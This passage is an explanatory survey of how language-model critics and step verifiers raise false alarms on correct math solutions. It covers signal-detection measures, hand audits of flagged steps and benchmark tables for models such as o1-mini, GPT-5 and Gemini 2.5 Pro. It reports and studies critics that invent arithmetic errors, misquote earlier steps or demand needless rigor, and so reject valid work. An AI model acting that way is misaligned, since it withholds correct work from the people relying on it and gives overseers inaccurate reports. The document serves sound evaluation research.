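# False alarms by language-model critics: invented errors and needless objections to correct reasoning steps

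## What critics do and what counts as a false alarm

A language-model critic is a language model that comments on a solution to a problem and judges whether the solution, or each step of it, is correct. In most studies another language model wrote the solution, and the problem is mathematical because experts can then settle whether the critic was right. Critics also review computer code and scientific papers.

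Critics miss errors, and they also report errors that do not exist. Given a solution in which every step is right, a critic may dispute a correct sum, misquote an earlier line or object that an obvious step has no proof. A report of an error in correct work is a *false alarm*. False alarms do harm because developers usually connect the critic to something that acts on its verdict, such as a second model that rewrites the solution. Each false alarm then wastes a repair cycle on something that was already right, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) point out in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*.

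### How a step verifier works

The critic receives a problem and a solution split into numbered steps. In *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), it returns the index of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is right. Several later studies use the same format. *PROCESSBENCH* asks only for the earliest error because the steps after it are hard to judge. If a step computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be correct but still rest on a wrong number.

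Models that score each step of a solution, and not only its final answer, go by the name of process reward models. The older, discriminative type is a classifier, which reads a step and puts out a number with no explanation. A *generative step verifier* writes out its reasoning about the step before it gives a verdict, a sequence that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides into "think" and "judge". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, write the score of step *t* as

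r̂ₜ = r(Yes | sₜ, aₜ, v₁…vₜ₋₁, vₜ)

Here sₜ is the problem and the steps so far, aₜ is the step being judged, vₜ is the model's critique of that step, and v₁…vₜ₋₁ are its critiques of the earlier steps. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" (the step is correct) after all that text. This method can produce false alarms in two ways. First, the model samples vₜ at random, so a second run on the same step can produce a different critique and a different verdict. Zhao and colleagues therefore average several runs and apply a threshold of 0.5 to the average. Second, the model reads its earlier critiques when it judges a new step, so a mistaken remark about the second step can affect its verdict on the fourth. Their verifier also writes and runs a short program to check the step, which gives it firmer evidence than its own prose.

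Critics differ in how much they write and how much they judge at once. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one model that gives only a verdict on each step and another that adds a rationale to each verdict. The models in *Generative Verifiers* (2024) write a rationale and then judge the whole solution. Mazaheri and Mazaheri ask the critic for a short form with five fields: a verdict, the first wrong step, a confidence, an error type (arithmetic, algebraic, logical, a misread problem or an unjustified step) and at most forty words of evidence.

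*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes a long critique in which the critic comes close to raising a false alarm about a correct four-step solution. The problem asks for the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block after a unit cube is removed from one corner. The second step of the solution correctly states that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. The critic writes "Wait a minute, is this accurate?", works through the geometry again, tries another approach and finally marks the step correct. If the text had broken off in the middle or the recheck had gone wrong, this doubt would have ended as a reported error.

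In training, developers use these verdicts as a reward for the model that solves the problems. In best-of-n selection, a model samples n solutions and the developer keeps the one the critic rates best. Khalifa and colleagues also use step scores to guide a search that builds a solution piece by piece. In a revision loop, a model rewrites its solution in response to the critique. Critics can also filter work for human experts. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a critic rejects candidate proofs it judges bad so that mathematicians need to read only the rest. A false alarm there means that mathematicians may never see a valid proof.

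### A correct solution and three false critiques

Take a problem from a school textbook. Notebooks cost 3 dollars and pens cost 2 dollars. Mia buys 12 items, all of them notebooks or pens, and pays 31 dollars. How many notebooks does she buy? A solver answers in five steps, all correct:

1. Let n be the number of notebooks and p the number of pens. Then n + p = 12 and 3n + 2p = 31.
2. The first equation gives p = 12 − n.
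3. Substituting this into the second gives 3n + 2(12 − n) = 31, that is, 3n + 24 − 2n = 31.
4. So n + 24 = 31, and n = 7.
5. Mia buys 7 notebooks and 5 pens, and indeed 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 31.

**An invented mistake.** The critic writes, "Step 4 is incorrect. Subtracting 24 from 31 gives 8, so the final answer is wrong." The subtraction in step 4 is correct, and redoing it gives 7. The critic's answer can also be ruled out by its total, since 8 notebooks and 4 pens cost 32 dollars, not 31.

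A critic can raise a false alarm by misreading an earlier step: "Step 3 is incorrect. Step 2 found p = n − 12, so the substitution should read 3n + 2(n − 12) = 31." Step 2 actually gives p = 12 − n. The critic's algebra is correct given the misquoted equation, and it leads to a whole-number solution, n = 11, so recomputing it won't expose the error. The error shows only when someone compares the quotation with the original step.

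A critic may demand **needless rigor**, as in this example: "Step 4 is incorrect. The solution subtracts 24 from both sides without citing the rule that permits this, so it does not rigorously establish n = 7." The solver indeed cites no rule, but nobody who set this problem would want one.

The invented mistake and the misreading are both *hallucinated errors*, because the defect the critic describes does not exist. A *needless rigor demand* is an objection that a correct step lacks a justification the task does not require. A reader can dismiss a hallucinated error by checking the solution, but dismissing a rigor demand requires knowing the standard the solution was meant to meet.

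A critic can accept a step's result and still flag the step. Mazaheri and Mazaheri quote a critique that confirms that 5 trees times 6 lemons a year times 10 years makes 300, but flags the step because "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". In their hand audit of false alarms, they count an alarm as wrong if the step is correct and the critic's evidence does not support the flag, and as defensible if a stricter reader could have raised it. Most of the alarms they read were wrong. Nie and colleagues use a second model to make nearly the same distinction. It marks each reported error as not real, minor (real, but no reason to reject the solution) or substantial. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which deals with advanced proofs, separates "over-strict penalization", such as rejecting a stability argument because it leaves out a routine derivation, from "interpretation mismatch". In its example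 of the latter, a verifier rejects a proof because it generates the Borel sets, a standard family of sets in analysis, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

Whether a demand for rigor is needless depends on the task. Nie and colleagues give their checking model a different policy for each benchmark. For olympiad solutions, a missing nontrivial argument is a substantial error even when the final answer is right. For research-level problems, where the graders accept expert sketches, the same kind of gap is minor if the solution gives a coherent route to the claim and nobody has shown that the route fails. So the same objection can be a hit under one policy and a false alarm under the other. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) contains a case that seems borderline to me.

 

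The verifier there rejected a proof that inverted the entries of a matrix one by one, because the problem's condition on the matrix allowed zeros on the diagonal. The human expert had accepted the proof by relying on an unstated convention that such matrices have strictly positive diagonals in practice. The rejection is a false alarm according to the reference label, but a strict reader would agree with the verifier.

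Whether a flag counts as a false alarm therefore depends heavily on the reference labels. An *error-free solution* is one in which every step is labeled correct, and a right final answer does not guarantee that. Among the solutions with right final answers that Zheng and colleagues collected, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad problems. A critic that flags a step in such a solution may therefore have found a real error. The labels can also be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, a benchmark of 200 model-written solutions with expert labels for each step, and reclassified five of its 42 valid solutions as invalid. One of the five relied on a false claim about how a rectangle can be divided into smaller ones, and before the correction, a critic that caught this error would have been counted as raising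 a false alarm.

### Rates, and names that point opposite ways

Three proportions describe a critic's alarms:

- The *hit rate* is the share of truly flawed steps or solutions that the critic flags.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct steps, or of error-free solutions, that the critic flags.
- *Alarm precision* is the share of the critic's alarms that point to a real error.

A critic with a low false alarm rate per step can still have a high rate per solution. If a critic flags 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will flag at least one step in about 23% of error-free solutions with five steps and about 37% of those with nine. These are roughly the average lengths of the error-free grade-school and OlympiadBench solutions, respectively, in the data of Zheng and colleagues.

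Hit rates depend on what counts as a hit. Mazaheri and Mazaheri count a hit whenever the critic calls a flawed solution incorrect, even if it blames the wrong step. Zheng and colleagues also require the critic to give the right step index, so a critic that rejects a flawed solution because of an imagined error in a correct step gets no credit.

Papers on verification mostly use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but they define them differently. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a false negative is a valid proof that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a flawed proof that it accepts. Nie and colleagues also treat valid solutions as the positive class, so their "false negative rate" is a false alarm rate and their "true negative rate" is a hit rate. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) likewise uses "false positive" for cases where the verifier was too permissive. *Evaluating Research-Level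 Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* instead calls the rejection of a valid proof a false positive. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory done with language models, also uses the term for unfounded objections, such as "demands for unnecessary generality". *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses it in a third sense, for a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses clearer terms, false rejections and false acceptances.

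Below, the target of detection is always a flawed step or solution. A critic scores a hit when it flags flawed work, a miss when it accepts flawed work, and a false alarm when it flags correct work, whatever term the original paper uses.

### Discriminability and criterion

A critic can reach a 100% hit rate by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing, without being able to distinguish good work from bad. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, measures that ability separately from how readily the critic raises an alarm.

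In its simplest version, the equal-variance normal model, the critic attaches a suspicion score to each piece of work. Scores for correct work follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for flawed work follow the same curve shifted upwards by a distance d′, and the critic raises an alarm whenever a score passes a fixed threshold. *Discriminability* is the distance d′. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

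d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it.

A critic that flags 80% of flawed solutions and 20% of correct ones has a d′ of about 1.68 and a c of 0, since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Suppose its developer rewrites the instructions until it catches 95% of flawed solutions, and d′ stays the same. Since z(0.95) is 1.64, z(F) must be 1.64 − 1.68, or −0.04. The false alarm rate therefore rises from 20% to about 48%, and c falls to −0.80. The table adds a lenient setting of the same critic and shows alarm precision when half of the work is flawed and when only a tenth is.

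| Setting (d′ = 1.68 throughout) | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision, half flawed | Precision, a tenth flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.80 | 52% | 5% | 91% | 53% |
| Middle | 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 31% |
| Strict | −0.80 | 95% | 48% | 66% | 18% |

The last column describes a critic that reads mostly sound work. At the strict setting, more than four in five of its alarms are false, although its d′ is the same as in the other rows.

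Many benchmarks report a single F1 score, which Zheng and colleagues define as the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. They chose it to balance being over-critical against being unable to find errors. If the critic in the table also located every error it caught, the middle setting would score 80 and the strict one about 67. F1 thus penalises excess strictness, but a low score could come from either a misplaced threshold or a small d′. Telling which requires both rates, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri test each critic on 929 correct solutions and 929 flawed ones.

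The term "conservative" can also be confusing, as they note. In signal detection, a conservative critic has a high criterion. It needs more suspicion before it reports an error, so it is lenient toward the solution's author. *Strict* and *lenient* avoid the ambiguity, since a strict critic has a low criterion and raises alarms easily.

The equal-variance model is an idealisation. If flawed solutions vary more than correct ones in how suspicious they look, the d′ computed from one pair of rates will change when the threshold moves, even though the critic has not changed. The trade-off between rejecting flawed solutions and keeping valid ones does not depend on the normal curves. Nie and colleagues sampled many verdicts on each solution and rejected it once enough of them were negative. They found that moving the cut-off only chose a different point on this trade-off, and that sampling more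 than a few dozen verdicts brought little improvement.

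## What critics claim to see in correct steps

Hit rates and false alarm rates count a critic's alarms but don't show what it objected to. Finding out what a critic objects to in correct work requires reading its objections one at a time, which few researchers have done. Mazaheri and Mazaheri did it for a small model that checks short mathematical solutions. Two other groups read stronger models' verdicts on competition proofs and found a different mix of objections.

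### Fifty false alarms read by hand

The critic in the audit, the open-weight model Ministral-3-14B, read error-free solutions from *PROCESSBENCH*, so every error it reported counts as a false alarm. The audit starts from 390 flagged items. The critic had to label each flag with one of five error types, and it chose "logical" for 39.0%, "arithmetic" for 24.1%, "algebraic" for 18.2%, "misread problem" for 14.1% and "unjustified step" for 4.6%.

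One author then read 50 of the flags, drawn in proportion to that mix. Besides "wrong" and "defensible", the author could label a flag "unclear", when the solution supported neither reading, or "label error", when the step was defective and the annotators had missed it. The author judged 41 flags wrong (82%), 8 defensible (16%), 1 a suspected label error (2%) and none unclear. With only 50 flags, the 95% interval for the share of wrong flags runs from about 69% to 90%. Even at the low end, most of this critic's false alarms are hallucinated errors, and a minority are needless demands for rigor.

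Seven of the eight defensible flags were among the 20 that the critic labeled logical, and none were among the 21 it labeled arithmetic or algebraic. This is expected, since a stricter reader might want another line between a premise and a conclusion but would still accept a correct sum. The sample is small, however, and the true share of defensible flags among the calculation complaints could be as high as 16%. Filtering out only the flags labeled "unjustified step" would leave most of the arguable demands for more justification in place, because the critic mostly labeled those "logical". It used "unjustified step" for fewer than one flag in twenty.

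The lemon-tree critique quoted earlier, which confirms the product 300 and then objects to the "unit isolation", is the paper's example of the majority that were wrong. The paper also includes an audit from outside the fifty, of a solution from the error-free pool. In it, the critic rejects the first step because the solution "arbitrarily assumes Z=2 without justification", and gives its confidence as 1.0. The paper does not reproduce the problem, so readers can't tell whether the objection has merit. If the quantity sought is the same for every Z, choosing 2 is an ordinary shortcut. Otherwise, the step needs a reason.

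One person made all the judgments in the audit, although the verdict on each case is public so that others can check it. The flags all come from one model given one wording of the instruction, and that model called error-free solutions incorrect in 69% of its runs, against 18.5% and 23.2% for the two Qwen models in the same study. A model that flags correct work this often may well invent a larger share of its complaints than a more cautious one does.

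All the models in the study are open-weight, and the authors switched off their reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Switching it on for the Qwen models lowered their false alarm rates to 6.3% and 5.9%. Ministral has no such switch, and the authors did not read the remaining false alarms from the Qwen runs. It is therefore still unknown whether critics that reason first mostly invent errors or mostly ask for too much. That question is more useful for deployed critics, which usually reason first.

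### Proof graders that take off too many points

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied a much stronger critic on harder material. Their ProofGrader gives OpenAI's o3 a proof, a reference solution and a marking scheme, has it grade the proof five times from 0 to 7, and takes the median. Experts also graded all 435 proofs, which were attempts by three language models at 145 competition problems.

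ProofGrader scored 12.2% of the proofs more than a point below the experts and 10.8% more than a point above them, so it does not lean strongly toward harshness. Before discussing their grades, two experts who graded the same proof also differed by more than a point in 12.5% of cases. Some of ProofGrader's deviations are therefore no larger than those between two human graders.

To understand the larger deviations, the group read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the expert score by two points or more. They describe several ways the grader gave too little credit.

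ProofGrader sometimes penalizes proofs that start badly and recover. On a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific olympiad, DeepSeek-R1 first wrote down incorrect equations and drew a false conclusion from them, then started again and produced a valid classification. ProofGrader counted the abandoned attempt against the proof, whereas human graders mark the final argument. In cases like this, its score could fall almost to zero. On a 2022 Putnam problem, DeepSeek-R1 analyzed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression. ProofGrader penalized the same flaw twice, by withholding the points for several checkpoints and then deducting again for a "major error". On a problem from the 2023 USA olympiad, o3 gave a valid argument with coordinates but mislabeled a point, and ProofGrader treated every later claim about angles and collinear points as unproven. The researchers also found geometry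 proofs fragile in general, because a grader that does not accept one routine angle equality may reject the long chain of claims that follows.

In each of these cases the grader objects to something that is really in the text (a false start, a wrong final expression, a misnamed point) but exaggerates its consequences. Ministral's typical complaint has no such basis in the text. ProofGrader's sort of false alarm is harder to dismiss, because a reader who checks the quoted line will find something wrong there. The Putnam proof was also genuinely flawed, so the grader was right to object to it but gave the wrong penalty. Ma and colleagues describe each pattern with an example but give no counts, so it is unclear which pattern is the most common among the fifty proofs.

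### Alarms that the annotators should have raised

Some apparent false alarms are correct objections, and the reference label is wrong. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Their verifier checks a proof as a whole and then in ever smaller parts, and rejects it as soon as any check reports an error. They took proofs that the graders had given the full 7 points but the verifier had rejected, and sorted the rejections by whether the reported error was critical, minor (a slip that is easy to fix) or nonsense.

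| Critic | Rejections read | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the supposedly false rejections by GPT-5-mini and the stronger models correctly identified critical errors. Pooled over the three models, this is a bare majority (27 of 50), and for GPT-5 alone it is 9 of 20. They were also reviewing their own method, which looks better when more of its alarms turn out to be real, and they do not describe blind reading or a second reader. The contrast with the small Qwen model is large enough to hold despite these problems.

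Some of the printed cases are easy to check, and in two of them the critic found a real error in a proof that had received full marks. One problem asks for a proof that, for infinitely many n, the number of perfect powers up to n divides n + 2024. The proof claims that, from some point on, no perfect power lies between two consecutive squares. GPT-5-mini objected that the proof counts the whole numbers in an interval by measuring its length, although an interval shorter than 1 can still contain a whole number. The objection is right, and the claim is false, since every cube that is not a square lies strictly between two consecutive squares. The other problem requires a polynomial Q of degree at least 2, but the proof uses a linear one. Even the small Qwen model noticed this error.

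A minor error can be hard to distinguish from a critical one. One proof constructs two polynomials using an auxiliary polynomial, which it gives as y²/4 − 1 instead of the y²/4 + 3 the argument needs. As written, the final pair does not satisfy the required equation, but changing that one constant repairs it. Huang and colleagues call the error a typo, while GPT-5-mini called it fatal. The proof would pass if graded on whether its idea works, but not if graded on whether the stated polynomials do.

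Huang and colleagues' example of a genuine misunderstanding is mislabeled. The problem concerns 120 students, some of whom love others, and a function f that sends any group of students to the set of everyone whom a member of the group loves. The proof takes a core group that f maps to itself and claims that each student in it must love exactly one student. Qwen3-30B-A3B objected that nothing guarantees this. Huang and colleagues judged the proof correct and said the model had misread the definition of f. But if every student loves all 120, f maps the full set of students to itself, and each student loves 120 people, not one. The proof's bound depends on the false claim, so the rejection was justified. One mislabeled case hardly changes a count of 18 to 1, but it shows that a second reading by hand can also mislabel an alarm.

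Label errors affect good critics far more than bad ones. Let ε be the share of supposedly error-free solutions that do contain an error, F the critic's true false alarm rate per solution, and H its hit rate on the overlooked errors. The benchmark then reports a false alarm rate of

F′ = (1 − ε)F + εH

If ε = 12%, roughly the share that Nie and colleagues found in Hard2Verify, a strong critic with F = 2% and H = 90% appears to have a false alarm rate of about 13%, and 86% of its supposed false alarms point to real errors. With the same ε and H, a weak critic with F = 60% appears to have a rate of about 64%, and only 17% of its supposed false alarms point to real errors. A hit rate of 90% is generous for errors that experts overlooked, but the contrast would remain with a lower one. For the same reason, Ministral's single suspected label error in 50 does not show that the *PROCESSBENCH* labels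 are accurate. Ministral raises so many false alarms of its own that a few percent of bad labels would hardly show.

GPT-5-mini, used as a pessimistic verifier, rejected 15% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench that had full marks. If the 20 rejections in the table are typical, half of these rejections identified real errors, and the false alarm rate was about 8% rather than 15%.

Labels can also mark sound steps as flawed. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels steps using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step in both prose and a formal version. Lean checks the formal versions, and the first step that fails and every step after it are labeled "incorrect". A formal line can fail while the mathematics is sound, so a second model sorts the failures into types. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 judge flagged steps without seeing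 the labels. Where the formal proof had merely applied an equation in the wrong direction, the judge found 28 of 30 steps sound, and the researchers removed such proofs from the data. In each of the two largest classes they kept, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, the judge still found 13 of 30 steps sound. These counts are estimates, because the judge also raises false alarms and misses errors. If they are roughly right, a critic that accepts a mislabeled step is wrongly counted as missing an error, and training a critic on these labels rewards false alarms.

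Developers often use *PRM800K*, a set of about 800,000 human labels for single steps, for training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites an estimate that about 20% of these labels are wrong. The estimate does not separate overlooked errors from invented ones, so it cannot be used to correct false alarm rates.

### How false alarms come about

None of these audits established why a critic went wrong in a particular case. Researchers have tested some explanations by varying the supposed cause and measuring the result, while others are plausible but untested.

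The simplest explanation for an invented arithmetic mistake is that the critic recalculates the step incorrectly and then objects because the solution's correct number doesn't match its own. The calculation complaints in the Ministral audit fit this explanation, because none of them was even defensible. Another possible explanation is the form that Mazaheri and Mazaheri had the critic fill in, which lists the verdict first and the evidence last. With reasoning switched off, a critic that fills in the fields in that order gives its verdict before it has room to calculate, and if it calls the solution wrong, it must then produce a reason. The lemon-tree critique reads like this, since the critic works out that the product is right and objects anyway. The drop in false alarms with reasoning on fits both explanations, because reasoning gives the critic room to calculate and also delays the verdict.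 Moving the verdict to the end of the form with reasoning still off could have separated the two, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri kept the form fixed because their comparison depended on it.

Missing context is a second possible cause. In the notebook problem, step 3 substitutes 12 − n for p, and a critic that saw only step 3 would have good reason to ask where 12 − n came from. Huang and colleagues guard against this by including the problem and the complete proof in the prompt when their verifier checks one part of a proof. They did not run a version without the complete proof, so the number of false alarms this prevents is unknown. Access to the whole text certainly does not prevent all false alarms. Ministral saw every step and still attributed 14.1% of its flags to a misread problem. ProofGrader saw the whole restarted olympiad proof and still marked it down for the part the writer had abandoned.

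The evidence is better for differences of convention, where critic and annotator apply different standards to the same step. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to follow the marking scheme literally and penalize any deviation, its average score fell from level with the experts' to 0.3 points below. When they replaced the marking scheme with a new one, written by the same model from the same prompt, agreement with the experts got worse, although the experts had treated their own scheme as a guide, not a checklist. With neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, o3 gave good proofs (those scored 5 to 7) 0.8 points less on average than it did with both. A grader seems to mark good work down when it does not know which steps the examiners take for granted or which routes they accept.

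Step-by-step critics may suffer from the same mismatch, but the evidence is indirect. The labels in *LeanPRM* mark a step as incorrect if it is true but inadequately justified. *PROCESSBENCH* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A critic trained on the first convention and tested on the second should flag some steps too early. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one critic on their own labels and another, in the same way, on *PRM800K*. The critic trained on their labels did better on four of five benchmarks and worse only on *PROCESSBENCH*, with an F1 of 74.9 against 83.0. The difference in conventions could explain the lower score, but F1 does not separate early flags from missed errors. Testing this would require reading the flags that come before the reference step and counting how many object to a missing justification. Mismatched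 conventions certainly cause false rejections by simple programs that compare a final answer with a stored one. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 answers that such programs had rejected, in which 38.5% were correct and most of the false rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

Finally, a prompt can presuppose an error, for instance by telling the critic to find the mistake in a correct solution. The wording of the instruction does affect how many alarms a critic raises, since a sentence urging leniency lowered Ministral's false alarm rate by about 14 percentage points. But the ordinary instruction in that study asks neutrally whether the solution contains an error, and Ministral still flagged most of the correct ones, so false alarms don't require a leading question. It is unknown whether leading questions mainly add invented errors or demands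 for rigor, because Mazaheri and Mazaheri read only flags raised under the neutral instruction.

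## How often critics flag error-free solutions

Reading critiques by hand shows what critics object to, but it is too slow for measuring how often they object across many models and problems. Researchers instead use benchmarks in which experts have already checked the steps, so nobody has to read the critiques. False-alarm rates measured this way range from almost 0 to almost 100%, and the single score that most papers report first hides much of this difference.

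### Labels for steps instead of answers

Zheng and colleagues' *PROCESSBENCH* contains 3,400 solutions, 1,179 error-free and 2,221 flawed, written by twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the earliest error in each solution, with a reference solution to consult. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the researchers dropped any solution on which no three experts agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions checked, presumably the most debatable ones, so the benchmark tests critics on fairly clear cases.

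Among solutions with right final answers, the share with a flawed step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. If a benchmark treated all 500 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers as correct, a perfect critic would flag 259 of them, and the benchmark would report a false alarm rate of 51.8% even though the critic raised no false alarms. The same critic's reported rate on GSM8K would be only 3.5%, so false alarms would seem to rise with difficulty.

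### Opposite critics with the same F1

A false alarm here is any answer other than −1 for an error-free solution, and a hit is correctly identifying the first error in a flawed one. Each cell below gives the false alarm rate and then the hit rate, in percent. The last three rows are process reward models, which only score steps. The others are general language models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as critics.

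| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8 / 44.4 | 97.3 / 41.9 | 98.5 / 32.4 | 99.2 / 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0 / 7.7 | 1.7 / 3.4 | 0.9 / 2.1 | 1.7 / 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.4 / 64.3 | 24.4 / 35.4 | 30.1 / 35.1 | 38.2 / 30.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1 / 72.5 | 5.4 / 43.3 | 5.9 / 31.0 | 9.5 / 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 / 70.0 | 23.4 / 54.4 | 41.6 / 45.8 | 34.4 / 45.2 |
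| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4.7 / 81.6 | 20.7 / 78.1 | 45.4 / 61.4 | 32.0 / 55.7 |
| o1-mini | 2.1 / 88.9 | 4.9 / 83.5 | 4.4 / 80.2 | 8.3 / 74.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 8.3 / 32.4 | 18.0 / 18.0 | 28.9 / 15.0 | 27.0 / 14.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17.1 / 61.8 | 30.8 / 43.8 | 68.1 / 17.9 | 58.1 / 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 4.7 / 53.1 | 9.9 / 48.0 | 12.7 / 35.7 | 13.7 / 29.8 |

On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B has an F1 of 5.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 6.5, although the first flags nearly every error-free solution and the second almost none. The scores are close because F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays near the smaller of its two inputs, whichever that is. Usable critics can also have the same F1 but very different false-alarm rates. On OlympiadBench, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models both score 46.7, but Llama-3.1 flags 30.1% of the error-free solutions and Llama-3.3 flags 5.9%. Llama-3.1 raises five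 times as many false alarms but locates four more errors per hundred flawed solutions.

A process reward model scores each step, so someone has to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong. For two Skywork models, the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on GSM8K and used it for every dataset. When they refitted the threshold to OlympiadBench, the smaller model's false alarm rate on that benchmark fell from 74.0% to 52.5%, while its hit rate stayed at about 15%. A more lenient threshold would normally lower the hit rate. The rate probably held steady because a critic that raises a false alarm early in a flawed solution gets no credit for the real error, so relaxing the threshold loses some errors and recovers others.

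The number of runs also affects the rate. The table's figures for open-weight language models come from a majority vote over eight runs. In a single run, always taking the most probable next word, QwQ-32B-Preview failed to mark as correct 32.6% of the error-free GSM8K solutions, compared with 4.7% under the majority vote. For OlympiadBench, the figures were 68.1% and 45.4%. The single run also located fewer errors. Some of the single runs may have ended without a usable answer, and the published figures do not separate these cases from false alarms.

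### Critics that call almost every step correct

These critics date from 2024, and most of the solutions they read came from models much weaker than those of 2025. *HARD2VERIFY* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used harder material, with solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiads. Fifty-two annotators labeled all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, and the labels then went through three rounds of review. A step was marked wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even if its own algebra was right, or if it invoked a result without adequate support. Under this strict standard, many demands for rigor count as correct detections, which should keep false alarm rates down.

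Critics gave a verdict on every step, and a solution counted as flagged if they marked any step wrong. In a separate test, they had to return only the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if they found no error, as in *PROCESSBENCH*. The counts below, out of 42 error-free solutions, were calculated from the published percentages.

| Critic | Correct steps flagged | Flawed steps flagged | Error-free solutions flagged, step verdicts | Flawed solutions flagged, step verdicts | Error-free solutions flagged, first-error question |
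|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 78.7% | 6 of 42 | 93.7% | 9 of 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 78.6% | 8 of 42 | 90.5% | 20 of 42 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.5% | 61.7% | 5 of 42 | 79.7% | 9 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 43.7% | 1 of 42 | 58.9% | 8 of 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 14.1% | 1 of 42 | 20.3% | 3 of 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.6% | 10.1% | 1 of 42 | 16.5% | 1 of 42 |

The weaker critics in the table raise few false alarms because they flag few steps of any kind. Llama-3.3-70B did respectably on *PROCESSBENCH* but accepts about 90% of the flawed steps here. Pandit and colleagues examined cases where Seed-OSS-36B, another open-weight critic, disagreed with the annotators, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims with only partial support. In one case, a solution stated a general identity but proved it at only one point, and the critic accepted the step without mentioning the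 gap.

Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 8 error-free solutions when it judged each step and 20 when it had to find the first error. In the second format, the critic is told to identify the first incorrect step, and only later in the instruction is it told that there may be none. Not every model flagged more solutions in this format (GPT-5-mini flagged 8 and then 6), but false alarm rates from the two formats are not interchangeable.

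The rate of false alarms also depends on which model wrote the solution. Gemini flagged about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and about 15% of those in GPT-5's.

These rates are imprecise because there are only 42 error-free solutions. GPT-5 flagged 6 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 28%, and Nie and colleagues later judged five of the 42 to be flawed. The published rates for process reward models seem to come from even fewer error-free solutions, since the percentages fit a total of 17 or 18. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 44% of these and Skywork-PRM-1.5B flagged 88%, so small process reward models can still be far too strict on material where prompted language models are too lenient.

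### Strict and lenient critics of advanced proofs

The verification part of *AdvancedMathBench* consists of 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof in full and recorded fatal errors, which break the argument, and recoverable ones, such as a slip of notation. A proof counts as correct only if it has neither. The researchers kept proofs on which a 35-billion-parameter model gave different verdicts when asked repeatedly, so false alarm rates are probably higher than on an ordinary mix of proofs.

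The table gives the rates for whole proofs, along with discriminability and criterion, which I calculated from them with the equal-variance formulas.

| Critic | False alarm rate | Hit rate | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.5% | 55.2% | 68.9 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
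| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
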